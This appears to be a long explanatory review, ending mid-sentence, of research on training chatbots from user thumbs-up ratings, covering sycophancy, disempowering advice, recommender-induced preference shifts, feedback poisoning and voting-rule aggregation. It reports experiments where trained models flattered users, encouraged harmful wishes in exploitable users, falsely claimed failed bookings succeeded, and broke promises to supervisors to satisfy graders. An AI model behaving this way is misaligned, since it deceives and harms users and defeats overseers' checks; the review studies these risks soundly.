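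They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about such a quarrel and imagined that they had asked an AI for advice. The researchers randomly showed them either an answer that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the Reddit voters. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

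| Effect of sycophantic answers | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more inclined to use it again. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility. This may be partly because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often and contained less about how that person might see things.

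These ratings rewarded advice that made people less conciliatory, to the disadvantage of someone who had no chance to rate it. It is less clear whether the raters themselves would have changed their minds, because they rated the advice immediately, before they could act on it and see the results. In the second experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have had good reason to stand firm.

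Extreme flattery does not seem to earn much more approval than ordinary flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with a chatbot, and another 198 asked one for feedback on their emails. Each participant talked to one of four versions of the same model: default, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic, or instructed to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The version instructed to be accurate was right 81.9 percent of the time under this pressure, the default version 59.6 percent, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

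People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, which was already fairly agreeable. With only about 50 people for each version, the studies could have missed a modest difference. If the pattern holds, users rate a chatbot lower for disagreeing but not much higher for being sycophantic. Training on their ratings would then make a blunt model more agreeable, but not necessarily extremely so.

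The extra accuracy also helped these users little. Their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used, and a debate about the working week has few correct answers. They may have been reasonable to prefer the more pleasant assistant.

### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

To find cases where users approve of responses that do real harm, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, which a conversation has if it could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. In some conversations, Claude told people they were right about a conspiracy against them. In others, it wrote out complete romantic messages and told people when to send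 them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. A moderate or severe risk of any type appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development.

The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down since late 2024. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, whichever of the three harms they risked. The share was well below average when there were signs that people had actually acted against their values or taken on a value judgement that wasn't theirs. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and then returned to say "it wasn't me"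 or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But the share stayed above average when there were signs that people had come to hold false beliefs.

The low ratings are partly due to the method, because the classifier identified many of these cases by users' expressions of regret. The high ratings for false beliefs are more worrying. Some people in this group had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed. They had had a chance to reconsider, but nothing had shown them that they were wrong.

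Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, so they can't say how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Someone in distress may be grateful for any attentive reply. But the pattern held across all the subjects people talked about, so it isn't merely due to people rating chats about relationships more generously than chats about code. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may have a lasting wish to defer to others on some matters. A busy person who lets Claude write an awkward email and is still glad a month later has lost nothing by their definition.

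Such approval need not dominate training. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers. Claude then produced 32 answers to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best one. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. The other standards in the reward model's training may have offset users' attraction to disempowering answers, but they did not lead the reward model to avoid them.

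### Help that costs effort

People may also mark an assistant down because it makes them work. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with an AI assistant, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working. For the first brief, about half used a version that asked questions before drafting anything. They had to specify their message, reader and intended result, then choose how to break up the task. The other half had an ordinary chat window beside their document.

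The questions led to better briefs. An AI judge that did not see the formatting scored them 0.09 points higher than briefs from the ordinary version, on a scale from 1 to 4. This is a small effect, roughly enough to put 61 percent of these briefs above the average ordinary one. People who scored a sample of the briefs found a larger advantage. Yet the writers rated the assistant that asked questions 0.34 points less helpful on a scale from 1 to 5, felt less in control, and reported more mental strain.

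These ratings were not necessarily mistaken. The writers who answered questions spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with about 16 for the others, and someone with a deadline might well conclude on reflection that a slightly better brief was not worth the extra time. But their ratings could not reflect what happened afterwards, when everyone wrote a second brief with the ordinary version. Those who had answered questions earlier gave the AI clearer instructions and again wrote better briefs, without taking noticeably longer. Three days later, 65 percent of them could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46 percent of the others, although only about half of all participants answered this follow-up.

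A company that trained on the helpfulness ratings would probably remove the questions, and people would lose a benefit they had no way of noticing. Kewenig and colleagues point out that the gain in quality appears only when the work is finished, and often only if the writer can compare it with someone else's.

Ratings of criticism are also hard to interpret. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that users of an AI system that reviews research papers found it less helpful as it became more critical. They also thought its list of a paper's weaknesses was the least accurate part of its reviews. If they were right, they had good reason to give lower ratings. But researchers have a motive to dismiss even fair criticism of their own work, and the ratings alone don't show whether that motive or the inaccuracy explains the lower scores.

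### Where reactions track quality

Reactions can be a good guide when people put an answer to use, as with the edits that programmers keep in Cursor. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) applies this idea to websites. Its dataset pairs 200 AI-generated websites with 355 recordings of people using them. An AI model inferred each site's faults from the recordings, and the researchers used this feedback to train models that write code. In comparisons judged by people, these models achieved the highest observed ratings in both model families tested. The alternatives included training on critiques written by people and on feedback from AI agents. The ranking is tentative because the human feedback came from only 24 people. Recordings could plausibly help, though, because they can capture faults that users would never mention, such as a checkout button that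 takes a minute to find.

A faulty program often fails within minutes, and the person who asked for it sees it fail and has to repair it. Bad advice about a quarrel may take months to do damage, much of it to the other party, and no test shows who was right.

The ability to check an answer probably matters more than the delay. A gardener who asks how to prune an apple tree has to wait a year for the result but can then judge the advice quite well. The people whose false beliefs Claude confirmed could wait just as long and learn nothing. High stakes can also make reactions more or less reliable. A programmer who will have to maintain the code has a reason to read it carefully. Someone whose marriage is failing has far more to lose from bad advice, but also a stronger wish to hear that it isn't their fault.

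Disempowerment potential is very rare in conversations about software, which fits this explanation. But this is weak evidence, because the definition concerns beliefs, values and personal decisions, which seldom come up when someone is fixing a bug. And even programmers can check only what they think to test.

### Asking people later

Interpreting existing reactions more carefully is a modest remedy. In a later version of his method, Kongsilp had the judge first decide whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm, settling for what was on offer, and thanks for the effort did not count. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether people are satisfied with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. The model classifies each recorded action as a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and its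 training focuses on the actions that would most distort the prediction if misclassified. Such methods give a better estimate of what people think now, but they can't show what people would judge after further reflection.

A company could instead ask for the rating later. Sharma and colleagues recommend training on long-term outcomes rather than immediate satisfaction, and suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time. But delayed ratings are hard to collect. Half of the participants in the writing experiment did not complete a survey only three days later, even though completing it would have entered them in a draw for 20 rewards of more than £30 each.

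The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 people follow a chatbot's advice to send an angry message, and 40 come to regret it. If 30 of the 60 satisfied people answer a survey but only 10 of the 40 regretful ones do, the company will find a regret rate of 25 percent when the true rate is 40 percent. Waiting for answers also slows training. Cursor's cycle of about five hours is too short to ask people how they feel a month later, so a company on that schedule would have to compute the reward mostly from early answers and use late ones to correct it.

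Asking people whether they regret advice is a better way to learn what they judge good on reflection than asking whether they are satisfied with it, but luck affects the answers. Somebody may regret sound advice to change jobs because the new employer went bankrupt, or be grateful for reckless advice that happened to work out. People must also remember the advice and recognise how it contributed to what happened. Sycophantic advice makes people surer that they were right, so those who received the worst advice may be the least likely to regret it.

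OpenAI has said it is trying to develop measures of long-term satisfaction, and these need not involve asking every user. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could combine its records of behaviour with a small amount of other data, using a model that allows for inconsistent preferences. In the numerical example, visits of nine items brought a benefit of either 1 or 9. A company could ask a few hundred people whether their visit had been worth the time, learn which kinds of content lengthen visits without improving them, and ignore that extra length when scoring everyone else's visits. This is probably the most practical of these remedies, because it needs few answers and leaves the fast training cycle in place. However, it works only if the people who reply are typical and can tell whether they benefited, and it does not help the other person in a user's quarrel.

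### Evidence that would settle the point

The most direct test would be to have people rate the same answers again later. A company could randomly assign users to a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or to an otherwise identical model trained without them, and record how they rate the answers. After a week, and again after three months, it would show them some of their old conversations, ask what had happened since, and have them rate the answers again. It would need to pay them enough that nearly all took part.

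If people preferred the same model each time, their first reactions would be a reasonable substitute for reflection. The result might well vary by subject. If the preference reversed for relationship advice but not for code, a company would have good reason to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for code and stop using them for relationship advice.

Some participants should also get new information before they rate the answers again, since they may learn nothing just by waiting. They could read a candid answer beside the flattering one, or hear how the other person remembers the quarrel. If most of them then changed their ratings, their original reactions were a poor guide to their considered judgement. If they still preferred the flattering answer, that would be their considered judgement, and a company that trained its model to be candid anyway would be overruling them.

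## Whether a model can shape the reactions that train it

People's considered judgement is a poor check on a chatbot that helped form it. If learner drivers could talk their examiner into lowering the standard, more of them would pass without driving any better. An overseer has to be independent enough of the chatbot to notice when it gets worse.

Training on reactions puts this independence at risk, because a reaction depends on the person as well as the answer. Suppose Tom asks a chatbot about his diet every day. The chatbot can get more thumbs-ups by giving him better advice, but also by persuading him that the diet is working, hiding its own mistakes, or making him fonder of the kind of advice it happens to give. The reward is the same in each case because the click is the same. This can happen without the chatbot planning it, because training makes answers that earned clicks more likely.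 If a little false reassurance pleases people like Tom, later versions will offer more of it.

### What researchers expected from recommenders

Researchers described this incentive in recommender systems before chatbots became popular. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender that a company judges by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can become more accurate by getting better at prediction or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. In this case the inputs are the users. Their interests may change, or some of them may leave.

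Researchers simulated a site where reading about a topic made people more interested in it, and where people who disliked what they saw came less often. Some recommenders simply learned to predict clicks. Others learned in groups of 20, and an outer procedure regularly replaced the least accurate fifth of each group with copies of the most accurate. The groups became accurate sooner, but they also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. No recommender was trained to change its readers, but the outer procedure favoured those that had, because their readers had become easier to predict. A company that tests several versions of a chatbot and releases the one that brings most people back, as OpenAI did with the version called HH, selects in a similar way.

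*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied induced preference shifts, which are changes that a recommender causes in its users' preferences. In a simulation, a short-sighted recommender that tried to please users at each step achieved an engagement score of 5.71, while one that planned for long-term engagement achieved 7.49. Measured against what users had wanted at the start, the same choices scored 1.99 for the short-sighted recommender and −0.08 for the one that planned ahead. The recommender that planned ahead had moved people towards preferences that were easier to satisfy.

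A thumbs-up right after an answer is closer to the short-sighted recommender's goal, while return visits over a month reward lasting influence. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less. But Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated users so that changing them would benefit the recommender, and they did not establish how often this happens with real people.

It is also hard to say which changes are bad. A chatbot that persuades someone with good evidence that a vaccine is safe has changed that person, and may well get a thumbs-up for it. Carroll and colleagues proposed penalizing the difference between users' preferences and those they would have developed if they had seen random items. In the simulation, this raised the long-term recommender's score, as judged by users' original preferences, to 6.21 and lowered engagement to 5.28. The penalty would also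 discourage some good changes, since people don't usually learn much from random items.

The concern has since moved to chatbots that adapt to individuals. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that such a system might gradually shift people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve their wishes. There is some evidence that language models can change opinions without anyone noticing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which suggestions from a model that favoured one opinion affected what people thought as well as what they wrote.

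### Training on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot would learn from users it could exploit. The researchers started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, let the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. The training method learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it didn't require comparisons between answers.

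The conversations began from about 128,000 different situations in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a therapist | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Good news, although the booking tool had failed where they couldn't see it | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk them out of the trip |
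| Asking whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Advice that led to an experience they enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them tried it |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The original model behaved well in almost all of these situations, except some about trying something harmful. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

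Users may not all reward bad advice, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues made only some of them exploitable. They described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2 percent were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible, because it could identify them from other details.

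Some invented numbers show why this pays. Suppose that 98 percent of users give a thumbs-up to careful advice 70 percent of the time and to harmful encouragement 10 percent of the time. For the other 2 percent, the figures are 30 and 90 percent. The rates of approval are then

careful advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.692

encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116

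careful advice for most, encouragement for the 2 percent: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.704

Treating the two groups differently scores higher, but only by 1.2 percentage points. If the chatbot can tell the groups apart, the reward does not discourage it from treating them differently. A company that looked only at average behaviour would see almost no change, because 98 percent of users would get the same answers as before.

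Standard tests missed the problem for much the same reason. They contained nothing resembling a conversation with an exploitable user. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored about as well as the original, and they scored the same when 2 percent of users were exploitable. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

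Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved scores on public tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and instead learned to discourage people from travelling. This is harder for an outside judge to recognise than a false claim about a ticket, because a remark about bad weather at the destination looks like ordinary advice.

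The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them exploitable. They admit that the setting in which users enjoy a harmful experience and then rate the chatbot more highly is unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on longer ones was too unstable to show whether a chatbot would learn to influence someone over weeks. The study is therefore good evidence that this kind of training can teach a chatbot to find and exploit a weakness that some users already have, but much weaker evidence that the training would make people more exploitable.

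Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters if even a small minority of real users reward harmful answers in this way. They also point to an experiment in which training on human evaluators' ratings led models to mislead the evaluators about factual questions and code. But they think hired raters are safer than users in one respect. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages, by contrast, reveal a great deal about the person who will judge the answer.

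### Models that attract their own judges

A model can also affect its training by attracting some people and putting off others, as with the chatty assistant whose approval rose when its critics left. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines a political version of this. In an earlier experiment with people, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers.

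The team trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, with 90 percent coming from Democrats for one copy and 90 percent from Republicans for the other. They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties disagree. The copies answered 12 to 41 percent of the questions differently, depending on the type of model. Some of this may be random variation in training, but the average difference followed party lines in all 15 runs.

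The 90 percent split was a deliberately severe test, and less intensive training produced differences on under 4 percent of the questions. Pooling the feedback also helped. The team trained a small model once under each condition, and differences fell from 31.9 percent when each copy learned from its own audience to 3.8 percent when both learned from the whole population. But a model trained on pooled feedback can still treat its users differently. One model trained on balanced feedback that named each user's party gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the questions.

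Who judges which answer can affect the ratings even when everyone is honest. Suppose Alice tends to call medical answers unsafe, and Bob tends to call political answers unsafe. If Alice judges a medical answer and Bob a political one, both answers are more likely to get a bad rating than if they swap. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) used people's past ratings to make such assignments. In a test with 48 people's ratings of hazards in road videos, these assignments could raise a trained model's average hazard rating by 3.6 points out of 100 or lower it by 3.5. The share of videos that the model rated as highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points or fell by 9.5. In similar tests with ratings of chatbot safety, the effect on the share of answers flagged as unsafe ranged from 5 to 63 points, though one of the four results could have been due to chance.

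With deployment feedback, the topic of a question affects who judges the answer, much as assigning judges would. People who ask a chatbot for their horoscope probably believe in astrology more than the public does, and they are the only ones who rate the answer. Liu and colleagues found that making some assignments by a rule that ignored past ratings made the road-video model harder to steer. Showing some of a chatbot's answers to people who had not asked the questions, as bridging would require, might have a similar effect.

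### Models that aim at the grader

Nothing described so far requires the model to have learned what earns a reward. A model that has learned this might aim to satisfy whatever judges its answers, even when it has also learned that people want something else. This is hard to detect, because a model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves just like one that aims to help, as long as the grader rewards help.

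In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found a way to separate the two. Their longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is usually an automatic process that scores the model's work.

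The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, according to which the grader prefers one way of writing a piece of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = (how often the first copy writes it the first way) − (how often the second copy does)

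If the first copy writes the code the first way 80 percent of the time and the second copy does so 30 percent of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model follows the users' preference instead. The documents have to give users and the grader opposite preferences, because when they mentioned only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same.

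The team applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

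They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it did so 9 percent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Before it saw any documents, the late version had broken the promise almost as often as it did in the first case, so the documents changed its behaviour mainly when they gave it reason to think that honesty would be rewarded.

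This evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main tests. These versions also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models.

If users' reactions are the grader, a reward-seeking model would aim for whatever makes them click. That can differ from the help they want, although someone who thinks that users are the overseers might welcome a model that at least tries to please its users rather than pass an automatic test. In the booking example, the customer wants a ticket, but the thumbs-up requires only that the customer believes there is one. A reward-seeking chatbot would convince the customer that there was a ticket if that were easier than booking one.

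Such a model would also be harder to correct. Højmark and colleagues worry that training against bad behaviour may teach a reward-seeking model what the grader checks without changing the model's aim. A company that penalises flattery might get a chatbot that avoids it only where the company looks. This remains a conjecture for chatbots, because the study didn't test a model trained on users' reactions. The researchers suggest that a model may follow simple habits of pleasing people in ordinary conversation and reason about graders mainly in tasks that resemble its training. Williams's chatbot learned to exploit users through ordinary trial and error, so a chatbot could cause harm without any reward-seeking.

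### Hostile and mistaken feedback

Users can also try to influence the model, as Kleine Buening and colleagues warned. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user with no special access could lastingly change a shared model's behaviour for everyone, including by teaching it false information. A coordinated group could presumably do this more easily. Companies can filter suspicious feedback, but an overly strict filter may also discard unusual but valid complaints.

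Honest mistakes may be more common than attacks. In Kongsilp's shopping simulation, a small model did 30 tasks a day, and a judge picked which attempts it trained on each night. When the judge knew the true result of each purchase, the model's score on a regular exam rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. Giving it the user's reaction before it judged did not prevent the decline, and models trained this way for a year ended with an average score of 5.

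A separate judge that read only the user's reaction did better at first. Nightly training never changed this judge, so the model couldn't make it more lenient. With the version that counted only clear verdicts, four of the five models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most a tenth of the attempts they had learned from were failures. So few reactions were clear that these models learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge was given the true result. Kongsilp suspects that the shortage may not fully explain the decline, because other models had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer attempts.

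Early mistakes did the most damage. Across all versions of the separate judge, seven of 20 models learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one scored below 28, and it had never learned from anything. These models often learned from only a few attempts on the first night, so one polite thank-you for a failure could make up most of their training. A large chatbot learns from far more reactions, so a single mistake would hardly affect it. But a mistake many users share, such as thanking a chatbot for a booking that doesn't exist, would not average out however many reactions the company collected.

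### What real deployments could show

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that training on thumbs-up ratings can make a chatbot more flattering, and Anthropic's data show that people sometimes approve of answers that may harm them. Neither shows that a chatbot in public use has learned to pick out vulnerable people or has changed what its users reward.

A company could test for the first with pairs of conversations that contain the same question but reveal different things about the user, such as whether they depend heavily on the chatbot. It would compare the model's answers before and after each round of training on reactions, and make the same comparison for an otherwise identical model trained without them. The conversations would have to resemble those the model learned from, because the bad behaviour in Williams's experiments often did not appear in other kinds of conversation.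 In practice, only the company has such conversations, so outside researchers would need its cooperation.

The company could test whether users' standards change by asking people to rate the same set of old answers when they start using a model and again six months later. Suppose approval of the chatbot rises from 70 to 80 percent in that time, while the same people's approval of the old answers rises from 70 to 77 percent. Most of the apparent improvement would then come from a change in users' standards. People's tastes also change for other reasons, so the company should randomly give some users a model trained without user reactions and see whether their ratings of the old answers rise as much.

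Rating old answers would not show whether people had changed their minds for good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a useful method for testing this. Its experiments on public policy, finance and health, with people in the United States, Britain and India, separately measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Both measurements are necessary because manipulation can fail, and people can also be persuaded by sound arguments.

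A company would have good reason to treat reactions as an independent judgement of its model if vulnerable users got advice as good as everyone else's and people's ratings of old answers stayed about the same. If those ratings rose only among people who used the model trained on reactions, the company would need some judges who don't use it.

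## What adding up reactions computes

Even honest judges who are independent of the chatbot will disagree with each other. Conitzer and colleagues pointed out that training merges their opinions by some rule, even if nobody chose one. This *aggregation rule* is unavoidable because an ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who asked the question.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. These students prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This serves most users slightly better, but the poorer ones may not find out how they could afford college. The reward model can't account for family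 income because it isn't given that information.

### Why the reward follows a Borda count

The standard way of training a reward model on comparisons follows the Borda rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the 18th century. An option's Borda score is the sum of the shares of voters who prefer it to each of the other options. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on this connection and gives a short proof of it. In its simplest form, the proof assumes that the company compares every pair of answers equally often, has unlimited data, and lets each answer have its own score.

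For each rival of an answer A, the reward model predicts the share of people who prefer A, using the sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards. Raising A's reward slightly raises all these predictions. The total training penalty then changes in proportion to

(predicted share preferring A − actual share preferring A), added up over all of A's rivals

If this sum is negative, raising A's reward reduces the penalty, and if it is positive, lowering A's reward does. Training therefore settles where the sum is zero. At that point, A's predicted shares have the same total as its actual shares, and that total is A's Borda score. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted share against every opponent, and so a higher total. Ranking answers by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

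Suppose the company collects three answers to the tenant's question about the deposit. A says plainly whether the landlord may keep it, B says the same with caveats, and C only recommends seeing a lawyer. Of the people who judge them, 55 percent rank A over B over C, and 45 percent rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score | Reward after training |
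|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B: with caveats | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C: see a lawyer | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

A majority of 55 percent prefers A to B, and the same percentage prefers A to C, but B gets the highest reward. The rewards imply that only 37 percent prefer A to B and that 73 percent prefer A to C. The two errors cancel out, since 0.37 + 0.73 and 0.55 + 0.55 both equal 1.10.

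B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last and 45 percent rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers with both strong support and strong opposition. Critics think this favours bland options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this effect may be one reason chatbots can feel like "the safe average", even apart from deliberate safety training.

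C's influence is harder to defend. Everyone prefers B to C, yet B wins only because C is among the options. If the company compared just A and B, A would win 55 to 45.

### Other ways of counting the same opinions

Many developers simplify their data before training by replacing a divided judgement with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule to one that ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests and gets the highest reward. Here the simplification decides which answer the chatbot learns to give, though an engineer might think of it as removing noise.

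Thumbs ratings lead to another rule. A classifier trained on them estimates the share of thumbs-ups among the people who rate an answer, so the winner depends on how readily people give a thumbs-up. If people approve of their two favourite answers, B gets 100 percent and A gets 55. If they approve only of their favourite, A wins by 55 to 45.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) argues that the usual method respects majorities better than the Borda result suggests, provided that a single person judges each comparison, as was mostly the case for InstructGPT. With only one judgment per comparison, however, the data don't show which comparisons divided people.

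Sometimes there is no majority favourite. If a third of people rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to this kind of training. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent collective ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options only by how people rank those two, and preventing any one person from dictating the result. A Borda count gives up the requirement about two options, so C can affect whether A or B ranks higher.

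It also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 55 percent who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, the scores would be 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, and A would win. Few ordinary users would think of this, but a coordinated group might.

Real reward models can also fail to respect unanimous preferences. They calculate all scores from the same set of parameters instead of setting each answer's score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank answer A above answer B even when everybody prefers B, because the parameters that best fit the other comparisons put this pair in the wrong order.

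### Near-duplicate answers

A language model that answers the deposit question twelve times might write ten versions of the plain answer, one answer with caveats and one referral to a lawyer. Suppose people like the plain versions equally, so each beats any other half the time. Everyone's opinions are the same as before, but each plain version now scores 9 × 0.5 + 0.55 + 0.55 = 5.60, and the answer with caveats scores 10 × 0.45 + 1 = 5.50. The plain answer wins because the referral, which always loses to the answer with caveats, now appears in a smaller share of the comparisons. The plain answer would also win if the model had instead written ten versions of the answer with caveats and one plain answer.

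Voting researchers call such near-duplicates *clones*. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding a clone can substantially change the rewards that standard training produces. They fix this by weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. If the plain answers, the answer with caveats and the referral each cover a third of that space, the ten plain versions share a weight of one third, and the answer with caveats wins again. When they tested the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the judges, adding clones changed the rewards from standard training significantly more than those from the weighted method.

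The repair requires somebody to decide which answers are close to each other. "The landlord may keep your deposit" and "the landlord may not keep your deposit" differ by one word, so a measure based on wording might treat them as near-duplicates. People can also disagree about whether an answer with caveats is a version of the plain answer or a different one. The company has to settle this before it counts any preferences, and its decision can change which answer wins.

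### How far the result can fall short

Researchers often judge whether A or B is better for people overall by the average benefit, or *utility*, that people get from each answer. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) bases this choice on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both choose consistently between risky prospects, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society has to rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities. Someone who cares more about the worst-off may reject the average, because it rates a benefit of 2 for everyone the same as 3 for half of people and 1 for the rest.

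Comparisons give only limited information about average utility, because they don't directly show how much people care. In the college example, suppose 80 percent of students get a utility of 0.2 from essay-writing tips and nothing from grant information. The other 20 percent get 1 from the grant information and nothing from the tips. Average utility is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the tips and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for the grant information.

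People sometimes choose the answer that benefits them less, but they do this less often when the difference is larger. The usual model gives the probability of choosing the better answer as the sigmoid of β times the difference in utility, where a higher β means more reliable choices. If β is 10, the better-off students choose the tips 88 percent of the time, and the poorer students choose the grant information practically every time. The tips still win about 70 percent of all comparisons. The poorer students care five times as much, but this only makes their choices nearly 100 percent reliable, compared with 88 percent for the better-off students.

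*Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a trained model delivers, in the worst case. A model that gave everyone essay tips would fall short by a factor of 0.20 / 0.16 = 1.25. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion better than

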